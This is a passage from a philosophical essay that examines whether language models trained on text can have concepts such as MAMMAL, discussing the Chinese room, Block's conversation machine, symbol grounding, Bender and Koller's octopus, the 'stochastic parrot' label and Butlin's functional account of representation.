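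1. Programs are purely formal. Their steps depend on the shapes of symbols and not on what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought that whales are mammals is about whales.
3. Form by itself does not amount to content and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore a program by itself does not amount to a mind and is not enough to produce one.

The Chinese room supports the premise that form is not enough for content, since the man has all the form without any of the content. Hardly anyone denies that minds have contents. Critics concentrate on the step from abstract programs to physical computers. A program on a shelf does nothing, but when a computer runs it, voltages cause other voltages. David Chalmers parodied the argument to make this point: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

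Searle could answer that a cake's crumbliness comes from its flour and butter, just as he thinks understanding comes from what brains are made of. The dispute is then about whether content depends on what a system is made of or on how its states cause one another and connect with the world. Many philosophers hold the second view. Some explain content by inferential role and others by a state's causal connection to the things it stands for, and on either theory a computer could have states with content. Searle accepted neither theory, but the Chinese room doesn't refute them.

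### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the store of symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The man is now the whole system, and he still doesn't know that a certain Chinese word stands for hamburgers. A defender might say that some subsystem within him understands. Searle objects that the only reason to think so is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that one can also describe the man's stomach as processing information, and nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

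The argument's weak step is to infer that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that something inside a person may do what the person cannot. Parts of a cricketer's brain solve equations that enable him to catch a ball, though he may be unable to solve them on paper. David Cole suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be the man's, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If running the program created a mind that understood Chinese, that mind would be distinct from his, so we can't tell from his ignorance whether it exists.

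I find nothing in Searle's replies that repairs this step.

But the objection doesn't show that the room understands either, and Searle is right that good answers can't establish this without further argument. So the question stays open, which is a bigger problem for Searle than for his critics, because he set out to prove that the room doesn't understand.

### The robot and the brain simulator

People learn what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them, so another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says this concedes his main point, because anyone who asks for a camera admits that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms. He does not know this, and though he has more symbols to match, he understands no more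 than before.

Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper is a poor way to connect a robot's camera to its arm, and that the failure of one connection doesn't show that every other would fail. He admitted that nobody knew which connections would make words stand for things. This is the symbol grounding problem, and it is pressing for a model whose only information about whales comes from text.

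The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions. Its defenders say that if the computer doesn't understand, it is hard to see how she does. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes. The man in the room looks up which valves to turn, and turning them eventually produces the Chinese answers. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of firings but lack the brain's power to cause thoughts. He allows that other materials might have this power, and that Martians might think with brains unlike ours, but he doesn't say what the power is.

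The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this answer now rests on the reader's sense that plumbing can't understand, rather than on what the man can tell about himself. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. The patient would go on talking exactly as before, yet on Searle's view she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words. It is hard to say when that would happen, or how she or anyone else could notice.

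Paul and Patricia Churchland gave another reason to distrust the intuition. In their example, someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves, but a hand moves far too slowly to make waves that anyone can see. A man running a language model by hand would be slower still. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps for each token, so if he worked nonstop at one step a second, he would take over 6,000 years to write "whales". Slowness alone may not rule out understanding, as Tim Maudlin argues, but people have no experience that would help them judge such a case. The brain-simulator exchange therefore rests on conflicting intuitions about unfamiliar machines.

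### Output, programs and experience

People draw three conclusions from the Chinese room, each needing different support. The most modest is that output does not prove understanding. One possible case of perfect answers without understanding is enough to support this, and a reader can accept it while still treating good answers as evidence. The story stipulates that the man's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so no question could expose him, but real models' answers aren't guaranteed to be that good. Searle himself says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with mental states, until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

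A stronger conclusion is that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if this is true, a machine that runs a program may still understand. Searle thinks that people understand many things and also run any number of programs, in the sense that programs correctly describe what their brains do, but he denies that they understand because of the programs. If the conclusion is right, a language model has the concept MAMMAL only if something besides its program contributes, such as a connection to real mammals or the right physical make-up.

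The remaining conclusion is that nobody in the room has the conscious experience of understanding Chinese. Many readers probably picture this, since the man stares at the characters and nothing comes to mind. Searle put his conclusion in terms of consciousness in 2010, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support the change.

The claim about output is directly relevant to what an evaluator can infer from a chatbot's sentences about mammals, and the claim about programs is relevant to whether the model could have the concept of a mammal at all. The claim about experience matters only if having a concept requires consciousness.

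### Whether having a concept requires consciousness

Searle came to hold that a mental state is about something in its own right only if it could be conscious, whereas a sentence or a state of a computer is about something only because people interpret it that way. Terry Horgan also holds that genuine aboutness requires conscious experience. If they are right, a model without experience has no concepts, however well it sorts things and draws inferences.

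None of the usual standards for concepts includes experience, though, and people seem to keep their concepts without it. A zoologist in dreamless sleep still has the concept MAMMAL. Psychologists have found that a word flashed too briefly for people to report can speed up their response to a related word, so a word's meaning can affect people's thinking without their noticing. Searle could accept both cases, because the zoologist will wake up and the people in the experiment could have been conscious of the word. Everyone known to have concepts is conscious some of the time, so we can't tell from human cases whether something that is never conscious could have concepts.

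The encyclopedia entry describes a person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers 12, though it feels to her as if she heard and understood a question about 10 and 14. If she always responds correctly to the question people actually asked, it would be odd to say that she misunderstood it. What she does with the question seems to matter more than how it feels. Daniel Dennett argues that Searle confused having meaningful states with being aware that they are meaningful.

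It makes sense to leave consciousness out of the standard for having the concept MAMMAL, because we can describe treating bats and whales as animals of one kind, and drawing conclusions about them, without mentioning experience. A philosopher who insists on experience can say that a model has at most something that functions like a concept. An evaluator would still need to find out whether the model has that.

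### Block's machine

A year after Searle's article, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gave a separate argument that internal workings matter. Only finitely many conversations could be typed by two people in an hour, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. Block imagines a large, well-funded team picking out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

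The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, stores the list of conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. If someone asks whether whales are fish, the machine can reply that they are mammals, because a programmer thought of that reply in advance. Block judges that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would converse sensibly for an hour about anything.

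Block compares his machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Anyone who learns how he does it stops crediting him with the brilliance. Block's argument is more modest than Searle's, because he claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies involves no intelligence, not that no program could produce intelligence. He allows that Martians might be intelligent with very different inner workings from ours, and that engineers might build an intelligent machine by equipping it to learn and solve problems. He admits he can't say exactly what richer processing his own machine lacks.

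Nobody could build Block's table of replies. If the interrogator makes thirty remarks in the hour and has just a thousand choices each time, the table needs 1,000³⁰ branches, or 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't weaken Block's case against defining intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, since a definition has to hold for imaginary machines too. But when a real machine holds a long and varied conversation, that is strong evidence that it is not reading its replies from a complete table.

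### Why a language model is not a table

Millière and Buckner point out that a language model is not literally a Blockhead, because it writes new text and can memorise only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights could hold about 45 gigabytes. A few trillion words of training text fill well over 10,000 gigabytes, so the model can't keep most of its training text word for word, let alone every possible conversation. To predict text it hasn't stored, it has to use regularities that hold across many passages.

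A chatbot can easily produce new text, such as a limerick in which a pangolin explains to a magistrate why it isn't a reptile. Very probably no one had written that limerick before, so the chatbot didn't just retrieve it. But it could still have used stored facts about pangolins, or a learned pattern for limericks into which it fits whatever animal the user names. A system can therefore be far more flexible than Block's machine and still lack the concept MAMMAL.

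### When nobody wrote the rules

Schank's group wrote its program by hand, while a language model's weights are set by training, but Searle's argument applies to both. Someone could print the weights in a book and give the man instructions for multiplying and adding them. He could even do the training himself, adjusting billions of numbers after each batch of text, and he would still know no Chinese.

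Learning weakens some of the reasons for agreeing with Searle. He wrote that whatever meaning a computer's states seem to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. That is plausible for a list of facts about restaurants that programmers typed in, but a language model learns how "whale" relates to "mammal" from its training text, not from a programmer. The model might still be echoing the people who wrote that text, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

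The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with them. He held that a state gets genuine content from the right history, through natural selection or learning, and that a machine built without such a history has only counterfeit mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a machine could apparently meet this condition by learning. Next-token prediction may not be the right sort of learning, however, because it rewards good guesses about text and doesn't directly reward being right about what the text describes.

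Andy Clark and the Churchlands agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but disagreed with him about neural networks, which they expected to process information in the way brains do. Language models are neural networks, though they are far from copies of a brain. Schank's group could read its program to find out why it printed that the man didn't eat the hamburger. Developers of a language model know what arithmetic it performs, but because the model learned how to produce its answers, they need research to find out what that arithmetic accomplishes. Saying that a language model "only follows rules" is therefore much less informative than saying the same of Schank's program.

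### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The October 2026 book *Agentic Large Language Models* retells the story of the room and calls the field deeply divided. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a sceptical conclusion close to Searle's with a different argument. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. They reject the suggestions that a model could borrow meaning by deferring to other speakers and that relations among concepts are enough for meaning. They allow that people can gain knowledge from the outputs, as a Chinese reader might learn about whales from the man's slips. Their argument is about whether the outputs have meaning, so it leaves open whether the model has the concept MAMMAL. It can't easily be extended to settle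 that question, because someone who thinks that models have concepts may also think that they have intentions.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) offers a looser defence of Searle. It partly accepts the systems reply but questions whether a rulebook for converting words into other words could exist for a language, and whether it would amount to understanding if it did. Programs now converse fluently in Chinese, which makes the first doubt hard to maintain.

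*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticises the standard replies for arguing about who understands without defining understanding, and asks what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can be asked to add any two numbers, and no finite list of answers covers every such question, so the book must contain a general method. Block would reply that only finitely many sums fit into an hour. But even for that hour his table would be impossibly large, so any book that could be printed would still need general methods. The argument works best for arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the method, but nobody has a comparable method for telling mammals from other animals.

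In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against leading theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Relying largely on evidence from activations, they conclude that models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Their case assumes that physical processes can explain representation, and they mostly set aside theories that base it on conscious experience. Someone who shares Searle's later view would therefore reject their starting point, however good the evidence from activations.

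### Which tests survive

If form can never be enough for content, then neither a model's output nor its computations can show that it understands. An evaluator might find an internal state that responds to whales, bats and pangolins alike and helps to produce the model's answers about them. Searle could call that state one more formal step, like a valve in the water pipes. Only evidence that the machine had the brain's causal powers would satisfy him, and he offers no test for those. He credits apes and dogs with minds because they behave coherently and are visibly made of the same sort of stuff as people. The argument against all such tests depends on the judgement that rooms and pipes can't understand, and the replies give good reasons not to rely so heavily on that judgement.

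The more modest claim, that no number of good answers proves understanding, still stands. Block's machine supports it without any assumption about what programs can never do. Evaluators can use answers as evidence against particular explanations, for instance by asking about an invented animal that no training text describes. They also have a reason to look inside the model, since two systems that give the same answer about whales may have arrived at it in very different ways.

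## Stochastic parrots and the octopus: whether text teaches more than word patterns

Searle's argument would apply to any program, however its rules were produced. Other critics argue from how a language model learns. They say it learns from text, and text doesn't contain what its words mean. On this view, a model that writes "whales are mammals" doesn't understand the sentence, because its training never included whales or anything else the words stand for.

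### The dictionary loop

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would define characters with more characters, so a learner could keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them meant. Someone who already spoke English might eventually work out the meanings, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, because they have a first language and know the kinds of things people write about. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and that a computer that handles only symbols is in the same position.

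He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the things it stands for. The problem is how a system's symbols could have that connection independently of how people interpret them.

Harnad also sketched a solution. A system with senses would form internal copies of what it sees, then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" would name whatever those features pick out. Once the system had enough such words, it could learn others from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes will recognise the first zebra she sees if she has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that the loop is no problem for a reader who already understands enough of the defining words, and examines how small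 that starting vocabulary can be.

Most people probably acquired the concept MAMMAL largely through words. Hardly anyone has watched a pangolin suckle its young, but a child who has experienced animals and milk firsthand can learn the rest from a definition. Solving the grounding problem therefore requires only a starting set of concepts grounded in experience, which a model trained only on text appears to lack.

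Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, like Schank's story program. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he thought a network might learn the sensory features. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), note that Harnad's target was therefore narrower than Searle's, and that he was hopeful about a solution. A language model is a neural network, but a model trained on text has no sensory features to learn, so Millière and Buckner say it faces a version of the same problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text, like other symbols, is ungrounded.

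### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this worry into an argument about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers try to get across. The relation M is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), each matching an expression with an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. If a lookout shouts "Whale ahead!", the intent may be to make the helmsman turn, and a helmsman who understands will turn.

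Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same from one use to the next. Bender and Koller assume that conventional meanings can be interpreted, for instance by checking whether a sentence is true of some world, but they don't choose between theories of what these meanings are. Both kinds of meaning therefore connect language to something outside it, which may be abstract, such as a bank account, or exist only in the speaker's imagination.

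In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with the sort of praise B used to send after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

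Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned what the words meant. When A accepted its earlier replies, she supplied the meaning herself, because English sentences usually come from someone who means something by them. They also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

### From missing data to missing meaning

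The story illustrates Bender and Koller's general argument that meaning relates language to something else, while a body of text contains only the language. A learner given only text therefore has no signal from which to learn which expressions go with which things. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more language, and in the story the octopus can listen for as long as it likes.

Data that contain only one side can still carry information about the other, so this inference is too quick. Bender and Koller themselves describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into words, and a projection can reveal a good deal about its source, as a shadow does. People write that whales, but not trout, come up to breathe, because that is how the animals behave. A learner that predicts text well has to pick up such differences, which come from the animals as well as from English.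 It therefore learns something about whales, though that might still fall short of learning what "whale" means.

Bender and Koller partly concede the point when they discuss computer code. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, without showing it what the programs do when run. They argue that the model couldn't learn to execute a program. Colleagues replied that GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify the result a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could use these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they count this as partial grounding. A model trained on prediction doesn't obviously need that ability built in. If a test says that adding 2 and 3 should give 5, a model that works out sums will predict the 5 better than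 one that doesn't. Ordinary prose contains similar pairings, such as a field guide's description of an animal followed by its class.

Bender and Koller also made a claim about arithmetic that has proved wrong. They asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and a reply with no number in it. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM" because solving it requires connecting the words to arithmetic. In May 2020, a few weeks before their paper came out, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Either text alone can connect words to arithmetic, or a system can do sums reliably without that connection. A defender of their argument can accept the second explanation, but must then concede that doing sums doesn't test whether a system grasps meaning.

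Current chatbots also handle the bear example well. They give sensible advice about bears, having trained on many survival guides, whereas the octopus had overheard only small talk. Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Current chatbots do not cleanly test that claim, because developers also train them on human ratings and often on images. Still, someone who expected them to produce fluent nonsense whenever a conversation turned practical would have been wrong in most cases.

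The conditions children need to learn language are a poor guide to what a language model needs. Bender and Koller cite reports that Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants learn to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from playing with a Mandarin speaker but not from recordings. They infer that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. But language models learn English grammar from text without any social interaction.

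The argument still holds for recognition by perception. Just as the octopus couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, a model that takes in only text can't pick a whale out of a row of photographs. If having the concept MAMMAL requires being able to recognise at least some mammals by perception, such a model doesn't have it. None of the usual standards for having a concept clearly requires this, although the strong form of Brandom's view comes close.

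### What "stochastic parrot" meant

The best-known phrase in the dispute, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by probability. They described a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, according to how likely the pieces are to go together, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other things. For example, it recommends weighing the environmental impact and financial cost of large models before building them, and documenting datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that the phrase began as shorthand for this wider critique and became misleading when people reused it as a complete account of what language models are.

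Bender still makes the claim just as strongly. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2025) quotes this sentence and rejects it in *Large language models have learned to use language*.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines the claim that a language model produces text by stitching together sequences of words it has seen with the claim that the words mean nothing to the model. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Locke thought parrots had no ideas for their sounds to stand for, and that objection would apply equally to a parrot that composed new sentences. A diplomat who assembles a speech entirely from stock phrases, on the other hand, may mean every word.

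### Evidence about the mechanism

Researchers can test the claim about mechanism, and some early results supported it. Bender and Koller describe a study by Niven and Kao of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Niven and Kao added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that words that had hinted at the right answer appeared equally often with the wrong one. BERT's score fell to chance. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another largely by how many words they shared. A model that does this would wrongly infer "the whale dived" from "the seal near the whale dived", and BERT scored well below chance on a test full of such cases.

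Other results are hard to explain by stitching. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text where each verb stood right next to its subject. The models still made the verb agree with the subject when many other words came between them. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model became worse at choosing the right verb form. So the model was using something more abstract than remembered phrases.

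In an informal experiment reported by Lupyan, people and GPT-5 each tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, and the two sets got similar ratings. Writing a sentence such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins" requires keeping the grammar while avoiding words that usually go together. That is roughly the opposite of what a system that only repeats common word patterns should be good at. The experiment was small and has not been published in detail, so it is weaker evidence than the study of verbs.

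Taken literally, then, the claim about mechanism is false of current models. But a model might still rely on surface cues for a particular concept, such as MAMMAL, even though it handles grammar by something better. This weaker claim is worth testing, and BERT's mistakes show how that can happen.

Lupyan wants to drop the label. He calls it "an insult to people's intelligence", because it implies that the 800 million people who use ChatGPT every week can't tell competent language from parroting. He says that use is what counts, and that his five-year-old uses language very well without being able to explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He is right that a model doesn't need a linguist's theory to be good at English. His argument from the number of users is weaker. People became attached to ELIZA, a very simple conversation program from 1966, even when they knew what it was, and A was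 satisfied with the octopus's replies. The fact that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT is good evidence that its output is useful, but they would find it useful whether or not the model meant anything by it.

### Evidence about the content

The claim about content, that the words mean nothing to a model, is harder to test. If someone holds this whatever the model writes and however it works, no experiment could change their mind, so they must first say what meaning requires. On Bender and Koller's definition, a test would check what the model learned from besides text and whether it can match words to things. On an inferential-role theory, it would check whether the model draws the right conclusions from "mammal". If words need intentions behind them, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, it would check whether the model has intentions. The same model could pass one of these tests and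 fail the others.

The octopus argument is better than the parrot argument because readers can check its predictions. It includes a definition of meaning, an account of what the training data lack, and predictions about what the learner won't be able to do. Some of those predictions were wrong.

### The redescription fallacy

Many people call language models stochastic parrots because they infer that a model trained to predict the next token does nothing else. This inference is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

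The argument ignores post-training, but how much this matters is debatable. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that post-training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core abilities with meaning largely unaffected, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. Lin replies, in effect, that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a filter that can be removed. Both may be right, because a small change to the weights can greatly alter how a model behaves while adding little to what it can represent. Lupyan's preliminary tests fit this view, since base models struggled to write truly meaningless sentences but could do so after post-training on a small dataset with no examples of that task. The dataset seems to have brought out an ability that the models mostly had already. If the same is true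 of the concept MAMMAL, a model that has it learned it mainly from predicting text.

The more important mistake is therefore to confuse what training rewards with what it produces. Natural selection rewards only leaving descendants, yet it has produced eyes and bat sonar. Recognizing this mistake removes a bad reason for thinking that training couldn't produce anything comparable in a language model, but it doesn't show that training has done so.

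The reply also doesn't refute Bender and Koller. They argue from what the training data contain, and Millière and Buckner agree that a model's data and objective plausibly limit what it can learn. It isn't a fallacy to say that a model never trained on text about whales couldn't have learned about them. Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict strings. They explicitly exclude systems trained on further data that goes beyond form, such as questions paired with answers about a passage, so the claim may not apply to chatbots.

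### Meaning as a web of relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the definition of meaning instead. In a 2022 paper that Millière and Buckner discuss, they argued that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and "justice" doesn't name anything one could point to. On this view, both get their meaning from how they relate to other concepts. People use their concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence of how those concepts are related, and a model could learn these relations without any direct experience of what the words describe. Linguists have long relied on a related idea, the distributional hypothesis, that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

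The examples support the theory better than MAMMAL does. Nobody can see a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the phrase because they have seen machines and motion, much as Harnad's learner understands "zebra". An account of MAMMAL has to explain what makes the concept apply to whales but not to sharks.

The relations between words may not be enough to settle what the words refer to. Suppose a text in an unknown language says that every glim is a dax, that no dax is a fep, and that every bort is a fep. A reader can work out that no glim is a bort. But "glim", "dax", "fep" and "bort" could stand for whales, mammals, fish and trout, or for violins, string instruments, wind instruments and flutes. Both readings fit the pattern, so the pattern doesn't settle which is right. It also doesn't settle whether the sentences are true, because if glims were trout and daxes were mammals, the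 first sentence would be false but the conclusion would still follow.

More text narrows the choice. The sentence "Glims feed their young milk" rules out violins if the reader knows what "feed", "young" and "milk" mean. A reader who doesn't know those words can try to reinterpret them too. Rival readings get harder to find as the web of related words grows, and perhaps no natural one remains for all of English. But a defender of Piantadosi and Hill would have to show that none remains, or find something outside the web to fix what words refer to, such as the links between words and things that the people who wrote the training text already had.

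Ned Block, who invented the conversation machine, also defended a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its role. His version doesn't fit language models easily, because the role has to extend from sensory input to bodily action, and Millière and Buckner note that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Block was also unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it. Millière and Buckner question whether statistics about which words occur together give a model the relations of support and consequence that the theory needs, or only an imitation of them.

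An evaluator can investigate that last doubt. If a model has learned the relations, telling it that a newly discovered animal is a mammal should change what it infers about the animal's blood, breathing and young, even where familiar wording would suggest something else. Passing this test would support Piantadosi and Hill on the part of meaning that consists in relations, but it wouldn't show that those relations are connected to anything in the world.

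### The octopus and the Chinese room

Bender and Koller cite Searle, and both stories feature someone who exchanges messages without understanding them, but Searle argues from what programs are, while Bender and Koller argue from what the training data lack. Searle thinks adding a camera would make no difference, whereas Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. The octopus isn't a program, and its brain is made of the kind of material that Searle thinks can produce understanding. It still learns no English, because it has access only to the messages passing through a cable and not to the things they describe.

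The octopus is in some ways better placed than a language model because it has experience beyond the messages it intercepts, and presumably knows about food, danger and relative size. Harnad thought that cryptologists succeed because they bring this kind of knowledge to an unknown script, so a clever enough octopus might work out more than Bender and Koller allow. A text-only model has no such experience, but it has far more text, written by millions of people about nearly everything. The dispute is about how far that text can make up for the missing experience.

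A 2022 survey asked researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and they split about evenly. At the time, most people had not talked to such a model. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, so the result is not a guide to current opinion.

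## Whether a model trained on text can have concepts of things in the world

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that GPT-3 had no concept of skin, but that a medical chatbot could have one even if it too processed only text. His argument depends on what the systems' internal states are for, not on how well either system writes or how much either could learn from text.

### What GPT-3 was for

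Like Millikan, Butlin holds that a state represents skin only if its function is to carry information about skin. A part's function depends on the function of the whole system. A medical chatbot, for example, might ask patients about their symptoms and advise them how urgently they need care. It succeeds when its diagnoses are right, which is more likely if it accurately records whether a patient has a red patch of skin on her leg. That record therefore represents skin. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way, which required information about which words tend to follow which, so Butlin allows that it represented the word "skin" but not skin itself. By the same reasoning, it represented the word "mammal" without having the concept MAMMAL.

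Butlin, following Evans, thinks a system has a concept of skin only if it can represent skin and recombine that representation with others. He expects medical chatbots to be able to do this, because they have to represent both swelling in an ankle and swelling in an abdomen. They also have to suppose that a patient has shingles before anyone has mentioned shingles, so that they can ask the right questions.

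GPT-3 seemed to know things about the world. It answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge quiz, without seeing any worked examples. Butlin argues that a correct answer about who was king before John may show only that the model represented sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common. He prefers this explanation because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat popular misconceptions too.

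Butlin holds that only proper functions settle what a state represents. A tool's proper function is the performance that guided its maker and so explains its form. An expedient function is a use that had no influence on its form. A screwdriver's proper function is turning screws, and opening tins of paint is an expedient function, however often people do it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so answering quiz questions was an expedient function. On Butlin's view, then, the fact that people use GPT-3 to find out about the world does not settle what its states represent.

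His point about misconceptions is the weaker of the two. People repeat misconceptions as well, and someone who says that bats are blind has a false belief about bats, not a true one about what people say. A better argument is that in pretraining, repeating a misconception is a success whenever the text contains it. Even so, appealing to function doesn't fully solve Fodor's problem of saying which of several things a state represents. A state that helps a model predict sentences about whales works because it matches what people write, which largely matches the facts about whales. Butlin's theory doesn't clearly show why the state should represent the sentences rather than the animals.

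### Training that rewards being right

Butlin contrasted language models with chatbots, but today's chatbots are language models with further training. If post-training gives their states a new proper function, his argument no longer counts against their having concepts and may support it. Millière and Buckner report that Mollo and Millière have defended this reply. Training a model on human preferences favours internal states that help it meet standards such as factual accuracy. A state that training preserves because it helps the model to be right about whales would have the function of tracking whales. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière also accept that some models achieve this in limited domains without human feedback.

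Their claim is narrower than it may sound. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes five things that people call grounding:

- referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing it stands for
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to perception and action
- relational grounding, which connects a word to other words
- communicative grounding, which is what speakers establish between them in conversation
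- epistemic grounding, which connects a system to a store of knowledge

Mollo and Millière argue that models can have referential grounding, meaning that their internal states can refer to things in the world, but explicitly take no position on whether models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what value such grounding has if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would have some value for the concept MAMMAL, since a concept that refers to nothing in particular is no use for thinking about mammals. But a state could refer to mammals and still be useless for drawing inferences.

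What post-training rewards also matters. A rater who thinks that koalas are bears will prefer an answer that calls them bears, so preference training selects for what raters believe and like, which is often but not always what is true. Developers avoid this problem when they can score results without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by running the programs a model writes. If developers scored a model's advice to wildlife rescuers by how many orphaned animals survived, the model would have to account for the fact that young hedgehogs need milk formula and young blackbirds don't. Its advice would work only if something in the model kept track of which animals are mammals, whatever people commonly write about them. Such training would give a state in the model a job concerning mammals, in Butlin's sense. Post-training on answers about animals probably relies much more on raters' opinions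 than on whether animals survive.

Explaining content by history has the odd consequence that a state can begin to represent something without any change in how it works. Suppose pretraining produces a state that responds to mammals, and post-training keeps it unchanged because it is useful. On Butlin's theory, the state may have come to represent mammals only during post-training. Donald Davidson raised a similar puzzle in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy talks just as he does but has no history, so a strictly historical theory implies that it has no thoughts. If the rest of the model also stayed the same, an evaluator who asked it the same questions about mammals before and after post-training would find no difference. So the dispute about function matters much more for what a state represents than for what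 answers to expect.

### Speakers who know very little

In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael says that the whale is a fish. He is wrong about whales, so his word "whale" refers to them even though he misclassifies them. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like this to argue for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

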